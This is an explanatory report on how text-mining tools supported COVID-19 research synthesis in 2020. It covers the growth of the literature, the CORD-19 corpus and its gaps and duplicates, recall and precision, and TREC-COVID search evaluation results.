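# AI-assisted research synthesis under time pressure: the evidence from COVID-19 literature mining

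## The COVID-19 literature surge and the steps of research synthesis

Research synthesis means finding, judging and combining the studies on a question. Doctors and governments rely on it because single studies are often small and their results often conflict. In AI-assisted research synthesis, software does part of this work by searching a collection of papers, sorting them, extracting facts from them or summarising them. These techniques are usually called text mining. During 2020, researchers built dozens of text-mining systems for COVID-19, whose literature was growing faster than anyone could read it.

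### A literature too large to read

The first papers appeared within weeks of the first reported cases. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) counts over 19,000 publications by the end of April 2020 and over 125,000 by the end of October. *Text mining approaches for dealing with the rapidly expanding literature on COVID-19* (Wang and Lo, 2020) gives an estimate, made on 12 September, of 55,000 to 100,000 publications, with many hundreds of new articles a day.

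The range is wide because sources count papers differently. LitCovid, a fairly strict database, includes only papers on the new virus that are in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. Even so, it grew by about 320 papers a day from May onwards, according to Chen, Leaman and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Action* (2020). An experienced reviewer needs between 30 seconds and several minutes to judge one record, as O'Mara-Eves, Thomas and colleagues noted in *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews* (2015). At the fastest rate, screening LitCovid's daily intake would have taken one person two hours and forty minutes, before reading any full papers. Much of that reading would have turned up no evidence, because most of the publications were commentaries, with many authors simply sharing their opinions, according to Chen and colleagues.

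The October count included 30,260 preprints, about a quarter of all the publications. Preprints are papers that researchers post publicly before peer review, in which other scientists examine a manuscript for a journal. Earlier epidemics had produced almost none. Fraser and colleagues found that researchers posted ten preprints about Ebola on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Researchers used preprints to share results quickly, since a life-science journal normally takes about six months from submission to acceptance. Journals also sped up, and *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* cites a median of six days from submission to acceptance for COVID-19 papers. Both routes brought results to readers sooner than usual, and often after less scrutiny.

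The systematic review is the established method of synthesizing medical research. Reviewers first write a protocol that sets out how they will search for studies, which ones they will include, and how they will assess and combine them. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 reviews from an international register and found a mean of 67.3 weeks between registered start and publication, with five authors on average. A team working at that pace from 16 March 2020, the day the White House called on AI researchers for help, would have published at the end of June 2021. Reviewers also tend to underestimate how long the work will take. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which covers reviews of animal experiments, found that reviewers expected to finish in a median of 6.8 months but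 needed 11.5, with publication at 16.2 months.

Many teams in 2020 turned to rapid reviews, which condense the process. Software offered another way to save time. In *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Coiera and Liu (2022) describe technology-assisted reviews since 2019 that took two weeks instead of twelve months, including one on the spread of the virus by people without symptoms. But Wang and Lo report that COVID-19 reviews already numbered in the thousands, so a few fast examples are a poor guide to the rest.

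### The steps of a systematic review

Each step of a review has a rough counterpart in text mining. The pairs below combine accounts by Wang and Lo, Coiera and Liu, and Marshall and Wallace (2019), whose *Toward systematic review automation* is a guide to the tools that existed just before the pandemic.

| Step | What the reviewers do | Matching text-mining task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Choose the question and write the protocol | Exploration of a literature by topic, to see what it contains |
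| Search | Query several databases and merge duplicates | Document search; recognition of study types such as randomised trials |
| Screening | Check titles and abstracts, then full texts, and discard ineligible studies | Text classification, which gives each record a probability of being eligible |
| Data extraction | Copy sample sizes, treatments and results into a table | Information extraction and question answering |
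| Quality assessment | Judge how far each study's design could have distorted its result | Classification of studies by risk of bias |
| Pooling | Combine the results, with statistics where possible | Summarisation across several documents |
| Updating | Repeat the search and revise the review as new studies appear | The same search and classification, running continually |

Each step works only with what the previous step passed on. A study that the search misses never reaches the screener, and a sample size copied wrongly ends up in the pooled result. Few of the records that a search finds are included in the review, on average under 3% in the sample of Borah and colleagues.

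For quality assessment, reviewers could use RobotReviewer, a program that picks out the sentences in a trial report that are relevant to bias and suggests a rating. Marshall and Wallace, who helped build it, describe its ratings as reasonable but less accurate than those in the reviews of Cochrane, a large international organisation that produces systematic reviews. They recommend that a person check each rating.

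Pooling is the step that corresponds least closely to what text-mining tools do. It usually means meta-analysis, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues define in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. Each study supplies an estimate, such as a drug's effect on the death rate, and the pooled figure is typically an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. Pooling can settle a dispute among small trials, but Deeks and colleagues warn that it can also "mislead seriously", for instance when the studies are themselves biased, because averaging does not remove an error that they share. A text summariser condenses sentences and does none of this arithmetic.

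A living review is one that its authors continually update. Cochrane piloted living reviews during the pandemic, reappraising the literature every one to three months, but Coiera and Liu doubt that expert labour alone could keep all reviews up to date in this way.

The tools were most ready for the early steps. In 2019, Marshall and Wallace judged that programs for recognising randomised trials were fit for use and that screening programs were mature. Data extraction tools were still prototypes, and machine learning could not yet automate synthesis.

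### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search or a screening program performs. Recall is the share of all relevant items that it finds. Precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant.

Suppose that 50 eligible studies exist on some treatment. A broad search returns 5,000 records, 45 of them eligible, so its recall is 45/50, or 90%, and its precision is 45/5,000, or 0.9%. A narrow search returns 60 records, 30 of them eligible, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%. High recall is hard to combine with high precision. *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains that catching vaguely worded studies takes many broad search terms, which also return many irrelevant records. A precision of about 0.9% is normal. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* reports a median of 0.83% for the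 original searches behind a set of reviews.

A systematic reviewer wants the broad search. Screening its 4,955 irrelevant records at 30 seconds each takes about 41 hours, but the broad search finds 15 studies that the narrow one missed. Missing studies are a worse problem than a known amount of extra screening, because the reviewer can't see what is missing and the missing studies may differ from those found. For example, trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, and a review that lacks them will make a treatment look better than it is. This is why O'Mara-Eves and colleagues warn that a search with limited recall may undermine the principle that a review rests on an unbiased set of studies.

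Computer scientists often combine recall and precision into a single number, F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. The broad search has an F1 of 0.02 and the narrow one 0.55, although the reviewer would prefer the broad search. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe to use for screening.

How much recall a review needs is still debatable. According to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, one missing study can change a review's conclusions, so only perfect recall guarantees the same answer, but a sufficiently large and unbiased sample of the literature may better serve a review of treatment effects. *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* provides limited evidence that lower recall can be enough. The researchers found that one review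 would have lost nine studies under two cheaper screening methods, and none of the nine had entered the review's in-depth analysis. This evidence comes from a single review, and the researchers could check it only because the slower method had already found the nine studies.

### What the software of 2020 could do

Keyword ranking was the oldest technique in use. It scores each paper by how often the query words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words, and lists the papers by score. The standard formula, BM25, also adjusts for document length. Keyword ranking misses papers that use only synonyms of the query words, such as "tumor" for "cancer", unless someone supplies a list of synonyms, as LitCovid's developers did.

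Text classifiers learn from examples instead. Marshall and Wallace illustrate the method with a program that recognises reports of randomised trials. People first label thousands of papers as trials or as something else. The program uses these labelled papers to compute a weight for every word, positive for "randomized" and negative for "systematic" (which suggests a review). It then adds up the weights of the words in a new paper and converts the sum into a probability that the paper reports a trial. Data extraction can work in much the same way on single words. For each number in an abstract, the program uses the neighbouring words to estimate whether it is the sample size.

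By 2020 the best systems had replaced word weights with language models of the BERT family, neural networks that take a word's context into account. Developers train such a model on a large body of text, then adjust it to one task with a smaller set of labelled examples. Two popular versions, SciBERT and BioBERT, were trained on scientific and biomedical writing. The models produced a score or label that indicated how well a passage matched a query, whether an abstract supported a claim, or where in a paragraph the answer to a question began and ended. They seldom generated text. Because they needed a lot of computation, several search engines used keyword ranking to draw up a shortlist and a neural network only to reorder it.

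The new disease caused problems for all of these methods. The word "COVID-19" did not exist when pre-2020 software was built, and authors kept inventing new variants of the names for the virus and the disease, as Chen and colleagues describe. Few teams had time to design anything from scratch. All but one of the applications in *COVID-19-Related Scientific Literature Exploration* (2022), a survey of literature tools, relied on existing models and algorithms.

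The language models of late 2026 can write text and carry out whole sequences of steps. The agents in *AutoSynthesis* (2026), for example, start with a plain-language question and produce a protocol, a database query, extracted results, a meta-analysis and a report. General deep-research tools, however, do not record which studies they exclude or where their values come from. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that logs both and reaches F1 scores of up to 0.776 in screening and 0.788 in extraction.

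### From the White House request to 39 systems

The World Health Organization declared a public health emergency on 30 January 2020. On 16 March, at the request of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a group of American institutions released CORD-19, a machine-readable collection of over 29,000 articles on coronaviruses, more than 13,000 of them with full text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coordinated the work. According to CSET's *Call to action to the tech community*, the White House wanted the country's AI experts to develop new text-mining techniques that could help scientists answer urgent questions about the disease. Experts at the US National Academies and the World Health Organization helped write the questions. Entrants were to submit their tools through Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions.

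The first round of Kaggle's contest had nine open-ended questions and drew more than 500 submissions. The submissions varied so much that the medical experts assessing them by hand found them hard to compare. For the second round, the experts designed tables, with columns such as the range of the incubation period, and asked entrants to fill them in from the papers. This made the entries easier to judge and the task similar to the data-extraction step of a systematic review. Meanwhile, over 55 teams entered TREC-COVID, a contest for search engines.

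Wang and Lo's survey, published in December 2020, catalogued 39 systems from universities, independent developers, and companies such as Google and Amazon. Most performed several tasks. Thirty offered search, 16 let users explore the literature by topic or keyword, and nine included visualisations. Seven answered questions, generally by highlighting a passage in a paper. Four built databases of linked facts, and only two produced summaries. One system, SciFact, labelled papers as supporting or refuting a given scientific claim, and another, Kahun, suggested diagnoses to clinicians.

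The catalogue covers the steps of a review unevenly. It lists many ways of finding papers but has no category for assessing study quality or pooling results. Screening programs such as ASReview and Rayyan did gain COVID-19 modules, but Wang and Lo discuss them separately from the 39 systems. They describe the systems qualitatively, without a common measure of performance. They were also not fully independent, since both worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which maintained CORD-19 and had built three of the systems.

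Engineers built several dozen working systems in about half a year, which proves that they can build quickly on short notice but not that any review finished earlier or that a doctor who relied on one was better informed. Researchers who now use AI to speed up AI safety research are in a similar position, with much stronger tools. It matters for them too which steps of research synthesis became faster in 2020 and whether the conclusions stayed sound.

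## Assembling a shared collection of papers

Text-mining software needs a corpus, a collection of machine-readable documents. Wang and Lo note that building a corpus and turning it into a working tool can take months or years. CORD-19 gave every team the same ready-made corpus. Most of the 39 systems in their survey used it in some way, so those systems would miss any paper it left out unless they also used other sources.

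### From publishers to a daily release

*CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners built the corpus. They collected papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, from the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database, and from the preprint servers bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv. Elsevier and Springer Nature also supplied full text from their back catalogues. The team later added PubMed, which lists far more papers than PubMed Central but holds only their abstracts.

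A paper qualified if its title, abstract or main text contained any of nine names for COVID-19, SARS, MERS or the coronaviruses that cause them, such as "2019-nCoV". Because a single mention in the main text was enough, the corpus covered decades of earlier coronavirus research and could include papers that mentioned a coronavirus only in passing. In mid-June 2020, just under 40% of its papers dated from that year.

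Many papers came from several sources, each with its own version of the metadata (title, authors, journal, date and so on). Software grouped the records that seemed to belong to the same paper and picked one as the main record, preferring those with a document file and a permissive licence. It then filled blank fields in the main record from the others. The team also removed items that weren't papers, such as tables of contents, but had no systematic method for finding them.

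Converting the papers to machine-readable text was harder. PDF files are designed to look right on a page, so software has to work out which pieces of text are headings, footnotes or parts of the same paragraph. A program called GROBID did this, and other software saved the result in a text format called JSON, with each paragraph, section heading and citation labelled. PubMed Central also supplied files that already had such labels. About 48% of the papers had a version converted from PDF and 37% had one converted from PubMed Central files, and these were mostly the same papers.

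Tables often hold the sample sizes and results that a reviewer wants, but extracting them required separate software. From 12 May, the team used an IBM program that extracted 188,000 tables from 54,000 documents. Only 33,000 of the tables entered the corpus. The team added a table only if its caption closely matched one found by the main converter, and the two programs often read captions differently.

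The team updated the corpus about once a week at first and daily from 26 May 2020. It later returned to weekly releases, according to the Allen Institute for AI's notes for users (2020). According to the same notes, the cleaning was good enough for most text mining but not for reading the papers directly.

LitCovid was the main alternative to CORD-19. Every day its curators picked out the new COVID-19 papers and sorted them into eight topics, such as treatment and transmission. At first two people did this part-time and largely by hand, and classifiers later took over much of the work. In September 2020 LitCovid held about 52,000 papers. CORD-19 had more than 260,000 entries, partly because it included preprints and research on older coronaviruses. CORD-19 resembles the broad search described earlier, with higher recall and lower precision, and LitCovid resembles the narrow one.

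### Gaps and errors that the tools inherited

About 105,000 of the 260,000 entries in CORD-19 (40%) had full text. For the rest, a program could read at most the title and abstract. On 1 May, when the corpus had about 60,000 entries, around 80% had full text. According to Wang and Lo, CORD-19 added PubMed as a source around 19 May, and that day's release had 128,492 entries. PubMed probably accounts for much of this growth and for the fall in the share of entries with full text. Before PubMed was added, a search of CORD-19 could miss papers that LitCovid already listed.

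Copyright was the main obstacle to including more full texts. Many publishers opened their COVID-19 papers through PubMed Central under temporary licences, but some did not, and Wang and Lo name the publisher of the medical journal JAMA as an example. Even an open-access licence may let people read a paper but not republish it in a corpus. The first release therefore split the full texts into four files by type of licence, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *CORD-19 Dataset*. Nobody knew how long the temporary licences would last, and Wang and Lo warned that publishers might revoke them, making both the corpus and the systems built on it unusable.

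Other gaps came from the choice of sources. Lo and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of non-English papers, especially Chinese papers from the first weeks of the epidemic, when most patients were in China. They had deliberately excluded government reports and white papers, and the social sciences were missing too. Research on other infectious diseases was mostly still behind paywalls, even where it might have helped.

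The text itself also had errors. *An Infrastructure for Curating, Querying, and Augmenting Document Data* (Subrahmanian, Sousa Amaral and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to make CORD-19 easier to use. An early version stored 29,000 articles as 1.7 million fragments of text. Many fragments had fewer than 20 characters, and some had more than 50,000. On Kaggle's forum, contestants reported duplicate entries, parsing errors and corrupted files. The NIST group saw signs that users dropped the many articles they could not decipher. If so, some tools covered less of the literature than the size of CORD-19 suggested, and people using those tools could not tell which papers were missing.

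Some of the metadata was also misleading. Publishers sometimes entered an unknown publication date as 31 December, so a program that sorted papers by date could place a paper published in spring at the end of the year. The same journal could also appear under both its full name and its abbreviation.

The layout of the files kept changing until the Allen Institute settled it on 26 May 2020, ten weeks after the first release. Earlier versions do not always follow the settled layout, so a program written in March could stop working in May.

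The NIST group rejoined the fragments into continuous text, repaired malformed records and added links to licences, authors and institutions. They published the result as a software package that let researchers load a known version of the corpus with a line or two of code. They had noticed that Kaggle contestants kept repeating the same preparatory work, such as loading the files and converting them to other formats. The shared corpus had saved teams the work of collecting papers, but much less of the work of cleaning them. The contest also left some 1,600 notebooks of code, mostly written by individuals, and the group saw no clear way to reuse or extend them.

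### How one study becomes two entries

CORD-19 merged two records only if they shared at least one identifier and had no conflicting ones. The identifiers included the number PubMed assigns to a paper and the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher or preprint server gives to each document. Later versions of the rule also accepted identical titles in place of a shared identifier, but conflicting identifiers still prevented a merger.

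Suppose that three records describe one study of 100 hospital patients, 20 of whom died.

| Record | Source | DOI | PubMed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PubMed | J1 | 501 |
| B | World Health Organization database | J1 | none |
| C | medRxiv (preprint) | M1 | none |

Records A and B have the same DOI and no conflicting details, so they become one entry. Record C, the preprint of the same study, has its own DOI and remains a second entry, even if the title is identical. If record B had a mistyped PubMed number, it would also have stayed separate.

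Suppose a program pools the death rates from this study and another, in which 30 of 300 patients died. The correct figure is 50 deaths among 400 patients, or 12.5%. If the program counts every entry as a separate study, it gets 70 deaths among 500 patients, or 14%. The pooled figure is too high and also looks more precise than it is, because it seems to be based on 100 more patients than the studies included.

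Lo and colleagues chose the cautious rule because they thought keeping a few duplicates was less harmful than deleting a document that might be unique. Keeping preprints separate also made sense because authors may change a manuscript substantially before a journal publishes it. The rule is reasonable for a search engine, where a reader who sees the same study twice loses only a few seconds, but poor for a program that counts or pools studies, unless a person or another program first links the versions.

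The rule could miss even identical copies of a paper. The Allen Institute's notes describe a paper with two rows in the metadata file, one from Elsevier and one from PubMed Central, with different dates and PubMed Central numbers. The maintainers knew that both rows described the same paper but kept them, because combining them would have required a new file format and broken many users' programs. In another case, a publisher had given two DOIs to the same PDF. The maintainers believed such cases were rare.

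The final version of CORD-19 had over a million entries, according to *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024). Sketch Engine's *What is the COVID-19 corpus?* describes a copy of that version with one document per DOI, which has just over 370,000 papers. The difference is only a rough measure of duplication, because some of the removed entries may have lacked a DOI or usable text, and the copy would still include preprints alongside their journal versions.

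### Papers that disappeared between releases

*Searching for scientific evidence in a pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the corpus more than doubled in size between the releases of 1 May and 19 May 2020, but that about 7,000 articles, nearly 12% of the earlier release, dropped out. NIST had wrongly assumed, in its *Round 3 Task Definition* for entrants to the TREC-COVID search contest, that each new document set would contain all of the previous one.

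About 2,000 of the 7,000 were still in the corpus under a new identifier, which could happen when a journal published a preprint. The other 5,000 or so were gone. Articles could drop out because the original source no longer offered them or they no longer met the inclusion criteria. About 600 of the 7,000 already had relevance judgements, the labels human assessors use to record whether a document answers a given question, and the organisers had to correct their files before scoring the next round. For the round after that, NIST's *Round 4 Task Definition* warned entrants that a later release might lack identifiers from an earlier one.

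These changes matter for research synthesis because other people should be able to repeat a systematic review's search. Someone who ran the same query on CORD-19 on 1 May and again on 19 May could lose studies as well as gain them. The maintainers dated each release and published a list of changes with it, so a team could state exactly which version it had searched. But Subrahmanian and colleagues found that users often did not keep track of versions, and recommend managing data versions as strictly as programmers manage code versions.

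### One corpus for everyone

CORD-19 helped teams build tools faster. A team from the University of Waterloo and New York University built the search engine Neural Covidex in about two weeks. People downloaded CORD-19 more than 200,000 times in its first three months. Without it, each team would have had to negotiate with publishers and write its own PDF converter, and few independent developers could have taken part.

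The drawback of a shared collection was that the tools missed many of the same papers. If a doctor searched for trials of a drug with three different systems, and all three searched CORD-19, they would all miss any trial that was absent from it, however good their algorithms were. If all three returned the same five trials, their agreement would mainly show that they ranked the same papers in similar ways, not that no sixth trial existed.

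Searching a second corpus was a better check, though not a fully independent one. LitCovid drew on PubMed, which CORD-19 also included from May. CORD-19 also included the World Health Organization's database. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept a collection that overlapped with both but added technical reports and white papers. Systematic reviewers could therefore benefit from adding CORD-19 to their usual search of several databases, but it was risky to replace that search with CORD-19 alone.

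### The end of CORD-19 and its successors

Lo and colleagues had promised regular updates until the end of the crisis was in sight. The last release of CORD-19 was on 2 June 2022, eleven months before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. Tools that relied on CORD-19 alone received no new papers after that date. According to Subrahmanian and colleagues, the maintainers looked back on the project favourably and said its lessons had improved existing services such as Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute's general search engine for scientific papers.

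A few months earlier, at the end of 2021, Microsoft had shut down Microsoft Academic Graph, a free index of scientific papers and the citations between them. CORD-19 had used the graph's paper numbers as one of six identifiers for merging records, and its field-of-study classifications to describe the corpus. The closure was a small problem for CORD-19, which had other identifiers and came to treat the Microsoft number as obsolete. It was a much bigger risk for projects that took their records from the graph, such as one living map of COVID-19 research.

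The non-profit OurResearch launched a replacement, OpenAlex, in January 2022. It could start from Microsoft's data because Microsoft had released them under an open licence, but users still had to adapt their software to a new supplier. The episode suggests that a living review needs a second source of records and a licence that lets someone else keep the data going if the provider stops.

Literature tools in 2025 and 2026 mostly search permanent indexes of all science or medicine, including Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and PubMed, so developers would no longer have to assemble a corpus from nothing for a new disease. Recent language models can also read a PDF page as an image, which avoids some of the conversion errors of 2020. Access to full text has improved less. The indexes list far more papers than they can supply in full, and a tool usually has only the abstract of a paywalled paper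 unless its user has a subscription or uploads the file.

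## Searching the collection

Most of the tools built on CORD-19 offered search, and one contest, TREC-COVID, measured in unusual detail how well search worked. Dozens of teams ran the same questions against the same papers, and people with biomedical training judged the results.

### Keyword ranking followed by a neural network

Many of the stronger search engines of 2020 used the two-stage design described earlier, in which keyword ranking produces a shortlist and a neural network reorders it. Researchers call the second stage re-ranking.

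The first stage usually relied on BM25, which gives a paper the following score:

score = sum over the query words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the paper. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words and small for common ones. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the number of papers in the corpus divided by the number that contain the word. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026), a study of re-ranking, uses 0.9 and 0.4. With those values, one occurrence in a paper of average length counts as 1.0 times the word's IDF, two count as 1.31 times and ten as 1.74 times. The factor never reaches 1.9, so a paper can't reach the top of the ranking just by repeating one word. In a paper twice the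 average length, one occurrence counts as 0.84 times the IDF.

Neural Covidex, which went online on 2 April 2020, added the second stage. According to *Rapidly Deploying a Neural Search Engine for the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset* (2020), BM25 supplied the candidates, and a version of Google's language model T5 estimated how likely each was to be relevant. Given the query and the text, the model predicted "true" or "false", and the probability of "true" was the score. Its developers had no labelled COVID-19 papers to train it on. *Covidex* (2020) reports that they used MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions with labelled answers, because earlier work had shown that such training carries over to other subjects. Training took about 4 hours for the smaller version of the model and 40 for the larger. The model can only rank the papers that BM25 supplies, so the first stage limits the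 recall of the whole system.

The third technique was relevance feedback, which uses people's judgements of some papers on a question to look for more relevant ones. For each question, the Covidex team trained a simple text classifier on the papers already judged. Words typical of the relevant papers then raised a new paper's score even if the query did not contain them. For a question about dexamethasone, a steroid, such words might include "corticosteroid" and "ventilation".

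### How TREC-COVID worked

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of search evaluations at NIST. Teams normally have two to six months to submit results, and assessors have another one to three months to judge them. For TREC-COVID, teams had about a week in the first round and assessors about ten days. The five rounds began between April and July 2020, and Roberts and colleagues give these figures for them:

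| Round | Submissions due | Articles in corpus | Topics | Teams | Submissions | Judgements so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 April | 51,103 | 30 | 56 | 143 | 8,691 |
| 2 | 13 May | 59,851 | 35 | 51 | 136 | 20,728 |
| 3 | 3 June | 128,492 | 40 | 31 | 79 | 33,068 |
| 4 | 6 July | 157,817 | 45 | 27 | 72 | 46,203 |
| 5 | 3 August | 191,175 | 50 | 28 | 126 | 69,318 |

In all, 92 teams made 556 submissions. The true number of teams may be slightly lower, because the organisers counted a team twice if it changed its name.

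Each topic had a short query, a full question and a longer description of what the searcher wanted. The query "dexamethasone coronavirus", for example, came with a question about the evidence for the drug as a treatment and a request for studies of both benefits and harms. The organisers took ideas for topics from social media and from searches the public had submitted to the National Library of Medicine. They added the dexamethasone topic in Round 5, just after a major trial was published.

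For every topic, a submission (or "run") listed up to 1,000 papers in order of likely relevance. Automatic runs involved no human help. In manual runs, people could do anything from adjusting a query to searching repeatedly by hand. Feedback runs were automatic but used the judgements from earlier rounds.

Nobody could judge every paper for every topic. With 50 topics and 191,175 articles, there were more than 9.5 million pairs to judge. The organisers assumed that an assessor could judge 50 articles an hour, so the whole job would have taken about 190,000 hours. They used a method called pooling instead, which Voorhees, Alam and colleagues (2020), in *TREC-COVID*, describe for Round 1:

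1. Each of the 56 teams chose one run as its first priority.
2. The organisers took the first seven papers that each of these runs listed for each of the 30 topics. Without any overlap between runs, this would have made 11,760 papers to judge.
3. They removed duplicates, which left almost 7,000. Assessors had already judged some of these, from three trial searches by the organisers, so just over 6,000 remained.
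4. Assessors labelled each remaining paper as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to its topic.

Including the trial searches, this produced 8,691 judgements, or about 290 per topic. Most measures then counted every unjudged paper as irrelevant.

The organisers published the judgements after each round, so from Round 2 onwards a team could have got a high score by listing papers that assessors had already called relevant. To prevent this, the organisers used residual scoring, which meant deleting every previously judged paper from each run and scoring the rest against new judgements only. If a run listed papers A, B, C and D, and assessors had already judged A relevant and C irrelevant, the organisers would score the run as if it had listed only B and D. The changes to CORD-19 between releases made residual scoring harder.

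### Measuring a ranked list

The main measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It rewards a run for putting the best papers first. A relevant paper earns a grade of 2, a partially relevant one 1 and any other paper 0. Each grade counts for less the further down the list it appears:

DCG = sum over positions i of grade(i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible list

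Suppose the first three papers on a list have grades 2, 0 and 1. The divisors for the first three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2, so the DCG is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. If no other paper on the topic is relevant, the best possible order is 2, 1, 0, which gives 2 + 0.63 + 0 = 2.63. The NDCG is therefore 2.5/2.63, or 0.95.

NDCG@10 uses only the first ten papers and NDCG@20 the first twenty, so neither is a good measure of recall. For the topic on the inflammatory response to COVID-19, assessors found 1,383 papers that were at least partially relevant. A run could have scored a perfect 1.0 on NDCG@10 with ten of them, a recall of less than 1%. NDCG at these cutoffs is useful to a doctor who reads the first page of results, but much less so to a systematic reviewer, who needs nearly all the eligible studies.

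### What the five rounds found

The best score of each type of run, from the results that Roberts and colleagues report, was as follows:

| Round | Measure | Best automatic run | Best manual run | Best feedback run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NDCG@10 | 0.608 | 0.684 | none |
| 2 | NDCG@10 | 0.625 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| 3 | NDCG@10 | 0.687 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| 4 | NDCG@20 | 0.722 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| 5 | NDCG@20 | 0.754 | 0.688 | 0.850 |

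Scores are comparable only within a row. Each round had new topics, a larger corpus and its own set of judgements, and the measure changed after Round 3. Residual scoring tends to lower later scores because it removes the relevant papers that teams have already found. Weaker teams also left, which may have raised the typical score. The rise in the top score from 0.608 for an automatic run in April to 0.850 for a feedback run in August therefore does not show that search improved by 40%.

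In Round 1 the best automatic run, from a team called sabir, used no machine learning or biomedical knowledge. It scored 0.608. The next team's run scored 0.603, but it had not contributed to the judging pool, so it may have lost points for good papers that nobody had judged. Still, none of the newer methods clearly outperformed decades-old ones at this stage. Three teams that used human help scored higher than any automatic run.

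Once judgements had accumulated, feedback made a large difference. In Round 2, two automatic runs were still among the top ten. By Round 5, the best automatic run ranked 33rd, even though 49 of the 126 submissions were automatic. Some of this could reflect which teams chose to use feedback, but runs from the same team also improved with it. In Round 5, Covidex scored 0.754 without feedback and 0.831 with it, while unique_ptr went from 0.724 to 0.850. These gains are much larger than the gaps between neighbouring teams at the top of the table.

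The improvement required a lot of expert labour. Before Round 5, assessors had made about 1,000 judgements for each existing topic, or some 20 hours of work per topic at 50 articles an hour. Someone who asked a new question in the first weeks of the pandemic had no such judgements, but a team that screens thousands of records for a systematic review produces them in the course of its normal work.

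### The Google and Amazon search tools

Google and Amazon both launched public search tools for CORD-19 without publishing formal evaluations of them. Google's tool combined keyword search with a BERT model that its developers had tuned on biomedical questions. Amazon's used machine learning to label the papers with medical concepts, such as symptoms and treatments, before indexing them. In *An Evaluation of Two Commercial Deep Learning-Based Information Retrieval Systems*, Soni and Roberts (2020) tested both tools in the first week of May 2020 on the 30 topics from Round 1 of TREC-COVID, which Roberts helped organise.

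To make the comparison fair, the two researchers removed papers that had not been in the corpus during Round 1 and cut all the lists for a topic to the same length. Two assessors then judged 141 papers that the commercial tools had ranked highly but that nobody had yet judged. The researchers compared the tools with the five Round 1 runs that scored best on bpref, a measure that ignores unjudged papers.

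| System | First five papers relevant | NDCG@10 | NDCG@10 without the 141 extra judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, question only | 67% | 0.539 | 0.510 |
| Amazon, question and description | 72% | 0.558 | 0.531 |
| Google, question only | 57% | 0.497 | 0.469 |
| Google, question and description | 61% | 0.511 | 0.480 |
| Best sabir run | 78% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Other four TREC-COVID runs | 63–67% | 0.523–0.556 | 0.523–0.554 |

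The sabir run, which Soni and Roberts trace to a very old search system called SMART, scored higher than both commercial tools on every measure. They attribute its success to careful use of the data fields in CORD-19. They conclude that deploying advanced methods without data from the new emergency may be dangerous and that "simple may still be best". The results support this more for Google's tool than for Amazon's, which slightly outscored the other four contest runs on NDCG@10 when given the full description. With only 30 topics, small differences like that one could easily be due to chance.

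The last column also shows the effect of not taking part in the pooling. Without the extra judgements, the two tools scored about 0.03 lower because some of the relevant papers they had found counted as irrelevant. The sabir score did not change.

### How far to trust the rankings

The organisers had worried that such shallow pools would make the results unreliable. Voorhees (2020), in *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1*, tested this by raising the pool depth from seven to fourteen and ranking the runs again. She compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Tau was above 0.95 for all four measures. A tau of 0.95 means that about 2.5% of pairs of runs changed order.

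A month later she added judgements of papers found by the Round 2 runs. This was a harder test, because those runs came from partly different methods. In *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools* (Voorhees, 2020), tau was still around 0.95, but one run rose 33 places when she ranked the runs by how many of their first five papers were relevant. That run had not been part of the original pool. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper (2020) explain in *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* that they produced it by writing ten differently worded queries for each topic and merging the results. The run had found relevant papers that assessors did not judge until later rounds.

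So the ranking as a whole was stable, but the method could badly underrate a system that found papers the others had missed. This is a serious fault for systematic reviewers, because a second search is useful mainly for finding studies the first one missed.

There is also reason to think that many relevant papers were never found. Voorhees considers this highly likely whenever more than a third of the judged papers on a topic are relevant. Eight of the 30 topics exceeded that limit in Round 1. By Roberts and colleagues' counts, 33 of 50 exceeded it in the final collection. They attribute the problem to overly broad topics and recommend that any future contest use more topics, each narrower.

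Voorhees and Roberts (2021), in *On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, applied the existing quality tests to the final collection and found no apparent problems, but acknowledged that no test can definitively prove a collection's quality. *Too Many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that a similar way of choosing documents to judge did fail in another TREC contest in 2021, because most topics had too many relevant documents. The TREC-COVID rankings are good evidence about which participating systems did better, but weaker evidence about how much of the literature any system found and about systems that work very differently from the participants.

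### Relevant papers and sound papers

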